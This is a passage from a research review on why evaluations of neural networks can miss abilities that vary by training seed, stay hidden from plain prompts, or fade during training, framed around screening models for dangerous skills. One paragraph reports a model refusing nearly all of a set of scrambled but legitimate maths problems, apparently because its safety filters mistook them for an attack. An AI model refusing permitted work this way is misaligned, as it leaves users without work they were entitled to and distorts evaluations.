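Such differences also appear in image recognition. Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Similarly, ten versions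 of a model that detects eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested models from 80 seeds on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%, because the models followed neither rule consistently. Adding layers made the models more consistent, so with six layers most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

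A larger experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. The researchers replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. Another group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. For a version three times the size, a 10% share was enough to get this result.

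Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that an ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow may reflect a gradual rise in the share of training runs that learn it. A developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. If a smaller trial model failed a test for a dangerous skill, a model of the same size trained with a different random seed might have passed.

A tester with several training runs could compare them and see how they differ. With one run, the tester sees whichever rule it happened to learn, and only on inputs where the possible rules would give different outputs. Testing later checkpoints may not help. Zhao, Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which these differences between runs persisted throughout training.

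### Abilities that plain prompts do not reach

Park and colleagues trained an image generator that could draw small blue circles from about training step 6,000, but at first it did so only when the researchers gave it exaggerated colour values or changed its internal activations.

Before step 6,000, the model's wrong answers were misleading. When asked for a small blue circle, it tended to draw something close to a familiar type that shared either the colour or the size. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. Which type the model copied depended on how strongly the training images differed in colour and in size. As training continued, the model began to treat colour and size as independent, but it still drew the wrong picture from a plain prompt.

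To find out what was missing, the researchers took a run that had eventually learned to respond to plain prompts and copied the part of its final network that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints. These modified checkpoints also produced the right picture from plain prompts, starting at about the same point in training as the other two methods began to work. The rest of the network could therefore already draw the picture, and learning to connect the prompt to it took longer.

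Incomplete captions in the training data can widen this gap. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle. The model succeeded every time after about 1,000 steps when prompted with exaggerated colour values, but three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps with plain prompts.

Someone testing these models with plain prompts would see no sign of the ability, even after repeating the question or asking for blue circles in other positions. This is a kind of brittleness, since the ability fails when asked for in the ordinary way but works under another way of asking.

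### Reworded problems and current models

Fully trained models also cope poorly when someone rewrites a problem without changing what it asks, which suggests that brittleness is not mainly a feature of early abilities. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic, which used altered school-level maths problems. Adding a single clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). GSM-Symbolic also found that 25 models did worse when only the names and numbers in 100 problems were changed, and concluded that the models had limited ability to reason logically.

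The conclusion about names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study with 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. The original study used 50 versions of each problem, but versions of one problem are about equally hard, so they aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder, and this accounted for half of those 8 cases. The researchers didn't re-examine the effect of added clauses or test OpenAI's models.

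In more recent tests, stronger models varied widely in how brittle they were. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, transformed the text of problems from a difficult mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, mixing two problems together or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to undo each change where that wasn't obvious. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some models with public weights lost around half their accuracy. On one year's problems, even Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

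Some of these losses have little to do with mathematics. Unscrambling text letter by letter is a separate task, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost entirely because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. From the score alone, one of the strongest models would have looked as brittle as the weakest.

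Small changes to a model's input can do more damage than elaborate ones. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on text with typing errors. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, the largest drop of any leading system in the comparison, although the sample size was only 100. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 predicted the results of short programs with 99% accuracy on a published set of inputs, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth when the inputs changed. The new inputs may have been harder, or the published ones may have been in the model's training data, so the drop doesn't measure brittleness alone.

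*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. Memorisation of published questions therefore can't fully explain why models are sensitive to wording, because it would mostly cause failures on the reworded versions.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes only names or number formats in 677 maths problems and counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the new version wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right in any wording, but which ones it gets right varies independently with the wording. Then 9% of pairs would be flips, and another 9% would go from wrong to right. The model would be brittle on individual problems, but its average score would stay the same, so the flip count alone would wrongly suggest a loss of accuracy.

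Brittleness seems to decrease as models improve. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models generally gave more consistent answers across paraphrases, though gaps remained. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The ordinary score was therefore a reasonable guide for comparing different models, though a poor one for comparing the nearly identical runs of D'Amour and colleagues.

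All these studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether the same abilities were more brittle earlier in training. They found that many abilities are still brittle when training ends, including in the leading models of early 2026. A tester who finds a brittle ability at a checkpoint therefore can't conclude that it is new or that it will become reliable.

### From early to brittle to visible

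The argument for broad testing depends on the reverse inference, that an early ability is brittle. This holds when a network learns a partial rule that lowers the loss well before it learns the full rule, as in the addition networks. Until the full rule forms, the ability fails wherever the partial rule does. But some networks learn a strategy early that generalises better than the one they later adopt, and brief fine-tuning can complete a skill that pre-training had almost finished. Early abilities are therefore often brittle, but a tester can't rely on this for a skill whose development nobody has followed.

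Whether testers can detect a brittle ability depends on what makes it brittle. If a rule covers only some cases, a tester who asks enough questions will find some that the model answers correctly. A shortcut is easy to notice, but it can make a model look more capable than it is. In screening for dangerous skills, this error is less serious than missing a skill, because it leads to a false alarm. An underspecified rule also succeeds on ordinary inputs, but those successes reveal little about how the model will behave on unusual ones.

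When plain prompts can't elicit an ability, its pass rate is near zero on every plain question, and a test with ten times as many plain questions will still miss it. Asking in a greater variety of ways helps. Exaggerating the colour values changes the input, so a test limited to inputs and outputs could have found the small blue circles at step 6,000 if someone had thought to try values outside the normal range.

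For language models, the closest equivalent may be rewording the questions that a model has failed, since some models then succeed. Nobody knows how often this would uncover a hidden dangerous skill. Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden abilities. An ability can stay hidden for a long time. In the runs where plain prompts never worked, it stayed hidden until training stopped.

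## How training replaces a strategy it has learned

The language models that learned arithmetic mostly added new rules to old ones. Some other networks learn one complete strategy for a task and later switch to another, even though both give the right answers on the training data. The first strategy disappears from the model's behaviour while the training loss keeps falling. The best evidence comes from small networks, because researchers can give them a task with known solutions and track each one during training.

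### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images followed by a query image, whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the most frequent label.

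Suppose the query is a theta and the three thetas in the prompt have the label 23. The model can find the matching images and copy their label, which is in-context learning. But theta has the label 23 in every training example, so the model can also memorise the pairing and ignore the prompt. This is *in-weights learning*, which means answering from associations stored in the weights during training.

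Both strategies give 23, so ordinary questions can't show which one the model uses. The researchers therefore built two tests. In the first, the prompt shows two characters, four times each, and labels them 0 and 1 at random. Memory doesn't help here, and a model that ignores the prompt scores 50% because the test compares only the answers 0 and 1. In the second, the labels are the usual ones but the query's character doesn't appear in the prompt, so only memory helps. Guessing at random among the 1,600 labels would score 0.06%.

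The main model had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters with 20 images of each. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had stopped after 500,000 training steps, when in-context learning was still improving and looked permanent. The new experiments ran for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the first test rose, peaked and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the second slowly rose. The training loss kept falling and the model got every training question right, so a developer watching only those two figures would not have noticed the change.

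The researchers then varied the set-up to see what made in-context learning last.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect on the peak, similar rate of decline |
| More images of each character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderately skewed data | Much later peak, slow decline |
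| Strongly skewed data | Never appears |
| L2 regularisation | No decline in the period tested, unless the penalty is too strong |

Skewed data have a few common characters and many rare ones, as text does with words. The researchers made the frequency of the k-th most common character proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 1, the most common character appears 100 times as often as the hundredth, and in-context learning peaked much later. With α = 2, the ten most common characters make up about 94% of the data, and the model relied on memory from the start.

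L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding their squares to the loss, was the only change that seemed to stop the decline instead of delaying it. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising the labels does. However, the models that kept learning from context under this penalty learned little or nothing in their weights.

Nobody had documented this kind of fading in large language models at the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that the many different words in natural language and their skewed frequencies may delay it, but they didn't train any large language models to test this. Instead, they replaced the images with the lists of numbers that represent words in Llama models. In-context learning didn't always appear on these data, but whenever it did, it later faded, and did so sooner than with images. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the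 same slow decline in another classification task.

Some tests detect the decline earlier than others. In a stricter version, the prompt swaps the usual labels of two characters, so that theta has 24 and phi has 23. When asked to label a theta, a model that follows the prompt answers 24, while one that relies on memory answers 23. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, accuracy on the swapped labels was already falling when the 0-and-1 test still showed no decline. The model could still follow the prompt when its memory didn't favor a different label in the prompt, but it had begun to answer from memory when the two conflicted.

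To test whether wider networks were simply better at in-context learning, the researchers also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently improved memorising but not in-context learning, so in the mixed task it probably helped in-context learning last by giving the two strategies more room. Penalising only the weights in the MLP layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, also slowed the decline of in-context learning, but penalising only the attention weights did not.

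### Two strategies with shared parts

Competition for room can explain why in-context learning fades, but it doesn't explain why in-context learning appears first if training eventually abandons it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a smaller transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The model learned 12,800 characters from prompts with two labelled images and a query.

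They found that the late strategy relied on both memory and the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model got 0.08% of answers right after very long training, against 0.008% for guessing. When the correct label was in the prompt but next to the wrong image, the model favoured it over the other label 98.7% of the time. For example, if the query is a theta and the prompt pairs a phi with 23 and a chi with 7, the model picks 23 because it has memorised that 23 belongs to theta. But it can use this association only to choose between labels in the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

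In both strategies, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. During in-context learning, the first layer's attention heads add information about each image to the label that follows, so the second layer can find the label whose image matches the query. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer's heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer finds the label that the model has learned to associate with the query.

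The researchers confirmed this by combining parts of different checkpoints. Once the first strategy had formed, replacing the second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the model's behaviour. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behaviour stopped changing, even though the second layer kept training. So the switch happened in the first layer, and the final model still contained half of the mechanism for in-context learning, which it now used for the other strategy.

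This sharing also helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, memorizing them didn't help, so the network could only solve the task by learning in context. It developed this ability much more slowly than in the original task, where it could also memorize the labels. When its second layer was taken from a fully trained hybrid model, it developed the ability quickly.

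That second layer came from a model that had once used in-context learning, so the researchers also tried second layers from a model trained only on questions that in-context learning can't solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not. If the hybrid strategy was already complete, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed it. In-context learning therefore needs some of the hybrid strategy's parts, but it has to form before the hybrid is complete. This relationship resembles *coopetition*, a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

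The researchers reduced this to a small mathematical model with the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Each of a, b, c and d is a list of numbers that gradient descent adjusts, and a star marks the target values. Both strategies need b and c, but in-context learning also needs a, while the hybrid strategy needs d. The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one list is multiplied by every number in the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its lists are right. The constant μ sets how much worse in-context learning is than the hybrid strategy in the end, and α sets how strongly a and d interfere.

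A version with single numbers instead of lists shows why one strategy replaces the other. If every target is 1 and both constants are 0.1, the loss is

L = ((1 − abc)² + 0.1)(1 − dbc)² + 0.1a²d²

| Parts learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| a, b and c (in-context learning) | 0.1 |
| a, b, c and d (both strategies) | 0.1 |
| b, c and d (hybrid strategy) | 0 |

In-context learning removes about 90% of the loss. Raising d from 0 to 0.1 then lowers the loss from 0.1 to 0.082. As d grows, keeping a above zero adds more loss through the interference term, so a shrinks back to zero. Gradient descent can therefore move from the first strategy to the second without the loss rising.

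The lists are needed to explain which strategy comes first. In the researchers' simulation, a, b and c had 20 numbers each and d had 160, and longer lists take longer to learn. As expected, in-context learning appeared first and then faded. Just before it was complete, the hybrid strategy briefly became slightly worse. The researchers had not designed the model to do this, but they found the same small setback when they went back to the real transformer's loss curves. This is good evidence for the model, although a few simulated runs never got past their starting plateau.

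If μ is zero, in-context learning eventually performs as well as the hybrid, and it persists because the model learns it faster. In real training, in-context learning does worse because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas the hybrid matches it to a label that never varies. To reproduce the zero-μ case, the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, though even with the original data it hadn't completely faded there in the time they allowed.

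Whether an ability lasts can therefore depend on a detail of the data that few developers would think to check. An ability that fades may also return, as in-context learning did in one variant of the small transformer with MLP layers and fewer images per character.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general reason why a model might learn a broad solution first and then replace it with a narrow one. They trained transformers on sequences of 16 examples, each made up of an input x, which is a list of eight random numbers, and an output y. They computed y by multiplying each number in x by its own hidden weight, summing the results and adding noise. They call the list of eight weights a task, t. The task stays the same within a sequence, so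 a model can estimate it from the earlier examples and use that estimate to predict the next output.

During training, every task came from a fixed set of M tasks. A model can therefore predict y in two ways. *Ridge regression*, a standard statistical method, estimates the task from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

X and Y contain the inputs and outputs so far, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. This works for any task. The memorising predictor instead stores all M tasks and takes their average, giving each one a weight of

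exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

It is the most accurate predictor possible on the training tasks, but it handles unfamiliar ones badly.

If each input is one number instead of eight, a task is a slope. Suppose the training tasks are the slopes 2 and −1, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1.2. The memorising predictor gives almost all the weight to the slope 2 and estimates 2.0. Ridge regression estimates 1.2/1.125, or about 1.07. The memorising predictor is therefore right if the true slope is 2, which the model has seen in training, but ridge is much closer if the true slope is 1, which is new.

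Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sets of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply. With very few tasks, the models learned the memorising predictor directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised. They call this *transient ridge*. Models trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished between the two predictors, and those trained on 362 or more moved to ridge and stayed there.

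To explain this, they used a result from the theory of Bayesian inference, which calculates how probable each setting of a model's weights is, given the data. For large amounts of data, the probability of the settings around a particular solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + c ln n

Here n is the amount of data, L is the solution's loss and c is its complexity. The solution with the lower F is more probable. The *local learning coefficient* measures complexity and works like a count of the weights that affect the loss. To estimate it, researchers make small random changes to the weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. The coefficient is low if many weights can change without raising the loss.

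Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and c = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.48 and c = 40.

| Amount of data, n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 756 |
| 14,400 | 7,296 | 7,295 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 48,461 |

The simple solution is more probable at first because the complexity term matters most when there is little data. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.02n exceeds 30 ln n, near n = 14,400, because its lower loss then outweighs its greater complexity. If the complex solution's loss were 0.49 instead, this wouldn't happen until about n = 31,000.

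For the transformers, ridge is the simple solution. As the number of training tasks grows, memorising them requires a more complex solution and lowers the loss by less, so the switch should come later. The researchers measured the coefficient in fully trained models. It did rise with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where transience began.

This theory is only an analogy for training a network. Bayesian inference considers all possible settings of the weights at once as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them. Nobody has shown that the formula, with training steps in place of data, describes that path. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and report two results that don't fit well. The coefficient stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that the transformers only partly implemented the memorising predictor.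 And according to the formula, the memorising predictor should always eventually replace ridge, but above 362 tasks it never did. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including too little training and too small a network, but couldn't decide between them.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that the general ability is a side effect of incomplete learning. On this account, training moves towards a single solution, the memorising predictor, from the beginning. It learns that predictor's simplest terms first, and a memorising predictor with only those terms is approximately the general one. Roughly, a model that has learned the average and spread of the training tasks, but not yet the individual tasks, has to treat a new task much as ridge regression does.

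Under either explanation, training can replace a general ability whenever a narrower solution fits the training data better. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, which studied sequences of random symbols, goes further and concludes that any general solution is transient if gradient descent can reach a narrower one that fits better. This condition matters because the models trained on 362 or more tasks had a better solution available in principle but didn't reach it.

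### Grokking, where memorising comes first

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and reaches perfect training accuracy, and a general method takes over only long afterwards.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums of 113 or more start again from zero, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but was mostly wrong on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

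The researchers worked out the network's learned method from its weights. The network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotating. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. It does this for five frequencies w = 2πk/113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2. The network did no better than guessing when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

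They could then measure the general method and the memorised answers separately at each checkpoint. The *restricted loss* is computed with only the five frequencies left in, and the *excluded loss* with those five taken out. Both changed gradually before the accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in this last phase.

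For a while, the network failed on new pairs even though it contained a method that would work on every pair, because the memorised part of the network interfered with its output. Someone who tested only its answers would have concluded that the method formed later than it did. The internal measures would have revealed the method sooner, but the researchers could define them only after analysing a fully trained network. The section on how often to test discusses whether such measures can serve as warnings during training.

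*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights much like L2 regularisation, removes the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the general method doesn't need. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their network when they trained it without regularisation.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the penalty favours the general method. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger output scores and usually larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. The total loss is

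L = (prediction loss) + ½αP²

where P measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A mechanism is more *efficient* if it produces the same output scores with smaller weights. If the general method needs P = 5 and memorising needs P = 8 for the same scores, the penalties are 12.5α and 32α. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general method and weakening the memorised answers.

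For the delay to occur, the general method must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and another that was correct only on the training examples. Training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. When the general table was more efficient but slower to gain strength, the simulation reproduced grokking. When both gained strength at the same speed, performance on new inputs improved immediately. When the general table was less efficient, performance on new inputs never improved.

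The account also predicts when grokking will reverse. Memorising requires larger weights for every extra training example, whereas a general rule covers extra examples without them. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset below that size. Its accuracy on new examples collapsed, which they call *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, they observed *semi-grokking*, where accuracy on new examples improved late and only partially, reaching 83% in one case.

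According to the theory, removing training examples is enough to cause ungrokking, even if no new data conflict with the rule. A model could therefore lose a reliable ability during further training on a small part of its original data, even though the rule still gives the right answer to every remaining question. These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so they don't show how often this happens when developers fine-tune a large model.

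### Which strategy comes first

Regularisation favours the general strategy in both grokking and the image-labelling task. The strategies appear in a different order because the general strategy is slow to learn in grokking and fast to learn in the image-labelling task. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested whether the difficulty of learning each strategy determines the order.

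Researchers have compared learning from a prompt to a biological trait that depends on the environment, and storing the answer in the weights to a trait fixed in the genes. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators. Selective breeding can turn the first kind of trait into the second. In a classic experiment with fruit flies, heat caused an unusual wing pattern in some of them, and after generations of selective breeding the pattern appeared without heat.

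They trained four-layer transformers on two tasks. One was a simpler version of labelling characters, with only two possible labels. In the other, the prompt contained ten points from a sine wave and the model had to predict another point. The researchers controlled how quickly the correct labels or the wave changed during training, and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. To see which strategy a model was using, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task and calculated

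S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the model's error when the prompt is treated as correct, and E_weights is its error when the training task is treated as correct. A score near 1 means the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

With characters whose labels never changed, the models first followed the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights, as in the earlier studies. With waves that changed moderately from step to step, they relied on their weights first and followed the prompt later. A single typical wave is easy to store in the weights, but working out a new wave from ten points requires the network to perform a form of regression on every prompt.

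To compare the strategies, the researchers added up a model's loss over the whole of training, in conditions where only one strategy was useful. Learning from the prompt had the lower total loss for characters, and storing the answer in the weights had the lower total loss for waves. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total loss appeared first.

They then made the labels much easier to memorise by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, in a setting where the prompt's labels were right 95% of the time and the correct labels rarely changed. With all the characters, the models relied mainly on the prompt throughout, but with 100 they first relied on their weights and later switched to the prompt. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks, because characters and waves differ in many ways besides how hard they are to memorise.

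The study is less convincing about which strategy models end up using. When the prompt's labels were always right, the models still relied on the prompt at the end of training, even if the correct labels never changed. Ku and colleagues conclude that memorising may have been too difficult. But they trained for only 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million sequences. In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning hadn't yet peaked after 16 million sequences, so these models might also have switched to memorising with more training.

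### When the early strategy is the general one

The first premise of the argument for broad testing, that training passes through crude heuristics on the way to a reliable ability, does not always hold. A strategy is early if it is easy to learn, and crude if it fails on many inputs. Memorised sums are both early and crude. Copying a label from the prompt is also early, but it works even for labels that the model has never seen paired with those characters, whereas the later hybrid strategy works only for pairings in the training data. Ridge regression is less accurate than the memorising predictor on the training tasks but more accurate on all others.

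A general early strategy should be easy to detect at the right checkpoint, because almost any question that calls for it will reveal it. But there may be no long stage beforehand in which the ability is crude enough to serve as a warning, and the ability may be gone by the end of training. A developer who tests only the finished model could then conclude that it never had the ability.

As with the shortcuts in sentence inference, the tester also needs questions on which the possible strategies give different answers. The researchers could write such questions for the image-labelling task because they knew of two strategies. Testers rarely have a list of the possible strategies for a large language model.

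## What saved checkpoints of language models show about lost abilities

Small networks can drop one strategy for another while their training loss keeps falling. In large language models, researchers usually can't identify the strategies, so they look for questions that a model answers correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. They have found many such questions, but an answer can change by chance, and an ability that a model no longer shows may still be in its weights.

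### Correct answers that come and go

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 4,000 maths problems. They trained each model once by reinforcement learning and once on correct solutions from a larger model, saving eight checkpoints per run. They then tested every checkpoint on the same benchmark questions, generating one answer per question with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token.

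A question counts as *temporally forgotten* if at least one checkpoint answered it correctly but the last one did not. The share of such questions is

P_TFS = P_ECS − P_FT

where P_ECS is the share that at least one checkpoint answered correctly and P_FT is the share that the last checkpoint answered correctly. The table gives the range across the six training runs. OlympiadBench and MATH-500 mostly ask for a worked-out answer, while GPQA has difficult science questions with four options.

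| Benchmark | Right at last checkpoint | Right at some checkpoint | Forgotten, share of all questions | Forgotten, share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 11.0–43.9% | 26.0–62.9% | 15.0–19.0% | 17–34% |
| MATH-500 | 36.2–79.8% | 66.0–90.4% | 6.4–29.8% | 32–60% |
| GPQA | 13.1–33.8% | 65.1–81.4% | 38.9–56.1% | 58–75% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The paper's abstract describes the range of 6.4% to 56.1% as a share of final errors, but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions, including those the last checkpoint got right. As a share of final errors, the range is 17% to 75%, with an average of about 47%. The abstract of a later version (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the range with "on average more than 20%" of final errors. The definition is unchanged, so this figure is also a share of all questions.

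The models' overall scores on the two maths benchmarks rose during the same training. For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on OlympiadBench from 22.1% to 39.7%, but on 19.0% of the questions, an earlier checkpoint was right and the last one was wrong. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed these losses.

### What guessing would produce

A model with no knowledge can get a high forgetting score. Suppose it guesses independently among GPQA's four options at each of eight checkpoints. It has a 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% chance of getting a question right at least once, but only a 25% chance of getting it right at the last checkpoint, so it would seem to have forgotten 65% of the questions. The real models scored lower, between 38.9% and 56.1%.

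Real answers are less independent than these guesses. Consecutive checkpoints have similar weights, so with greedy decoding a checkpoint will often give the same answer as the one before it, whether right or wrong. The model may also answer some questions correctly throughout, or keep choosing the same wrong option.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B got 33.8% of GPQA questions right, which is what a model would score if it could reliably answer about 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest. If it guessed independently at every checkpoint, including the seven before the last, its forgetting score would be 57%. The actual score was 40.9%, about what three or four independent guesses before the last checkpoint would produce. So the GPQA results fit a model that mostly guesses and sometimes changes its guess, and they are weak evidence that it lost any knowledge.

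After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 13.1% on GPQA at the last checkpoint, the lowest score there. Guessing should give about 25%, so this model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of its apparent forgetting may therefore come from answers that it didn't finish or put in the wrong format.

In their 2026 version, Li and colleagues added TheoremQA, a set of 800 questions that require free-form answers, which are much harder to guess correctly than multiple-choice answers. Two models trained by reinforcement learning had forgetting scores of 21.9% and 20.4% on these questions, so guessing among options can't explain the whole effect.

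Even without options, though, a change from right to wrong may reflect only a tiny change in the model. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.51 at one checkpoint to 0.49 at the next, and a single wrong answer has the remaining probability, greedy decoding goes from always right to always wrong. In a long solution, a small change in the weights can alter one early token and, as a result, everything after it. Greedy answers from different checkpoints can therefore behave partly like repeated samples from the same model. If a question had a steady pass rate of 0.3 and the eight answers were independent, it would have a 64% chance of counting as forgotten.

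### Equal numbers of attempts

To rule out luck, a tester needs to give the last checkpoint as many attempts as all the checkpoints combined. Li and colleagues did this when they tested *temporal sampling*, their method for getting better answers. They drew either 64 answers to each question from the last checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B or eight from each of its eight checkpoints, and compared how often at least one was correct.

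Spreading the attempts across the checkpoints raised the share of problems solved on three sets of American maths competition problems, by over 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, five answers from different checkpoints did as well as 64 from the last one.

If r_j is a question's pass rate at checkpoint j, and k_j is the number of answers drawn from that checkpoint, the chance of at least one correct answer is

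1 − (1 − r_1)^k_1 × (1 − r_2)^k_2 × ...

When the pass rate is the same at every checkpoint, only the total number of answers matters, so luck helps both methods equally. Spreading the attempts across checkpoints has an advantage only if the pass rates differ.

Splitting answers between checkpoints can help even when the last checkpoint is no worse overall. Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a pass rate of 0.1 on question A and zero on question B, and the last checkpoint has the reverse. Their average pass rates are equal, but the last checkpoint has lost the ability to solve A. Drawing 64 answers per question from the last checkpoint almost always solves B but never solves A, so the average is about 50%. Drawing 32 answers per question from each checkpoint solves each question about 97% of the time.

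This comparison is better evidence of real losses than the forgetting scores, but it rests on few questions. AIME has 30 problems a year and the AMC set has 40, so the gains amount to about six, five and one extra problems. Li and colleagues left AIME 2024 and AMC out of another comparison because those sets had too few questions. But they also found an advantage with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on one training method.

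The losses also seem gradual. The 2026 version gives pass rates for ten AIME 2024 problems at six checkpoints. One problem's pass rate varied between 0.47 and 0.78, and another's between zero and 0.19. Sampling error accounts for some of this variation. No problem went from reliable success to consistent failure.

In tests for a dangerous skill, even the loss of a low pass rate matters. A model with a crude version of the skill might succeed only once in ten attempts, and a few hundred more training steps could reduce that rate to almost zero. A test of the last checkpoint alone would then miss a skill that the model had briefly shown and more training might strengthen again.

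### Losses between stages of training

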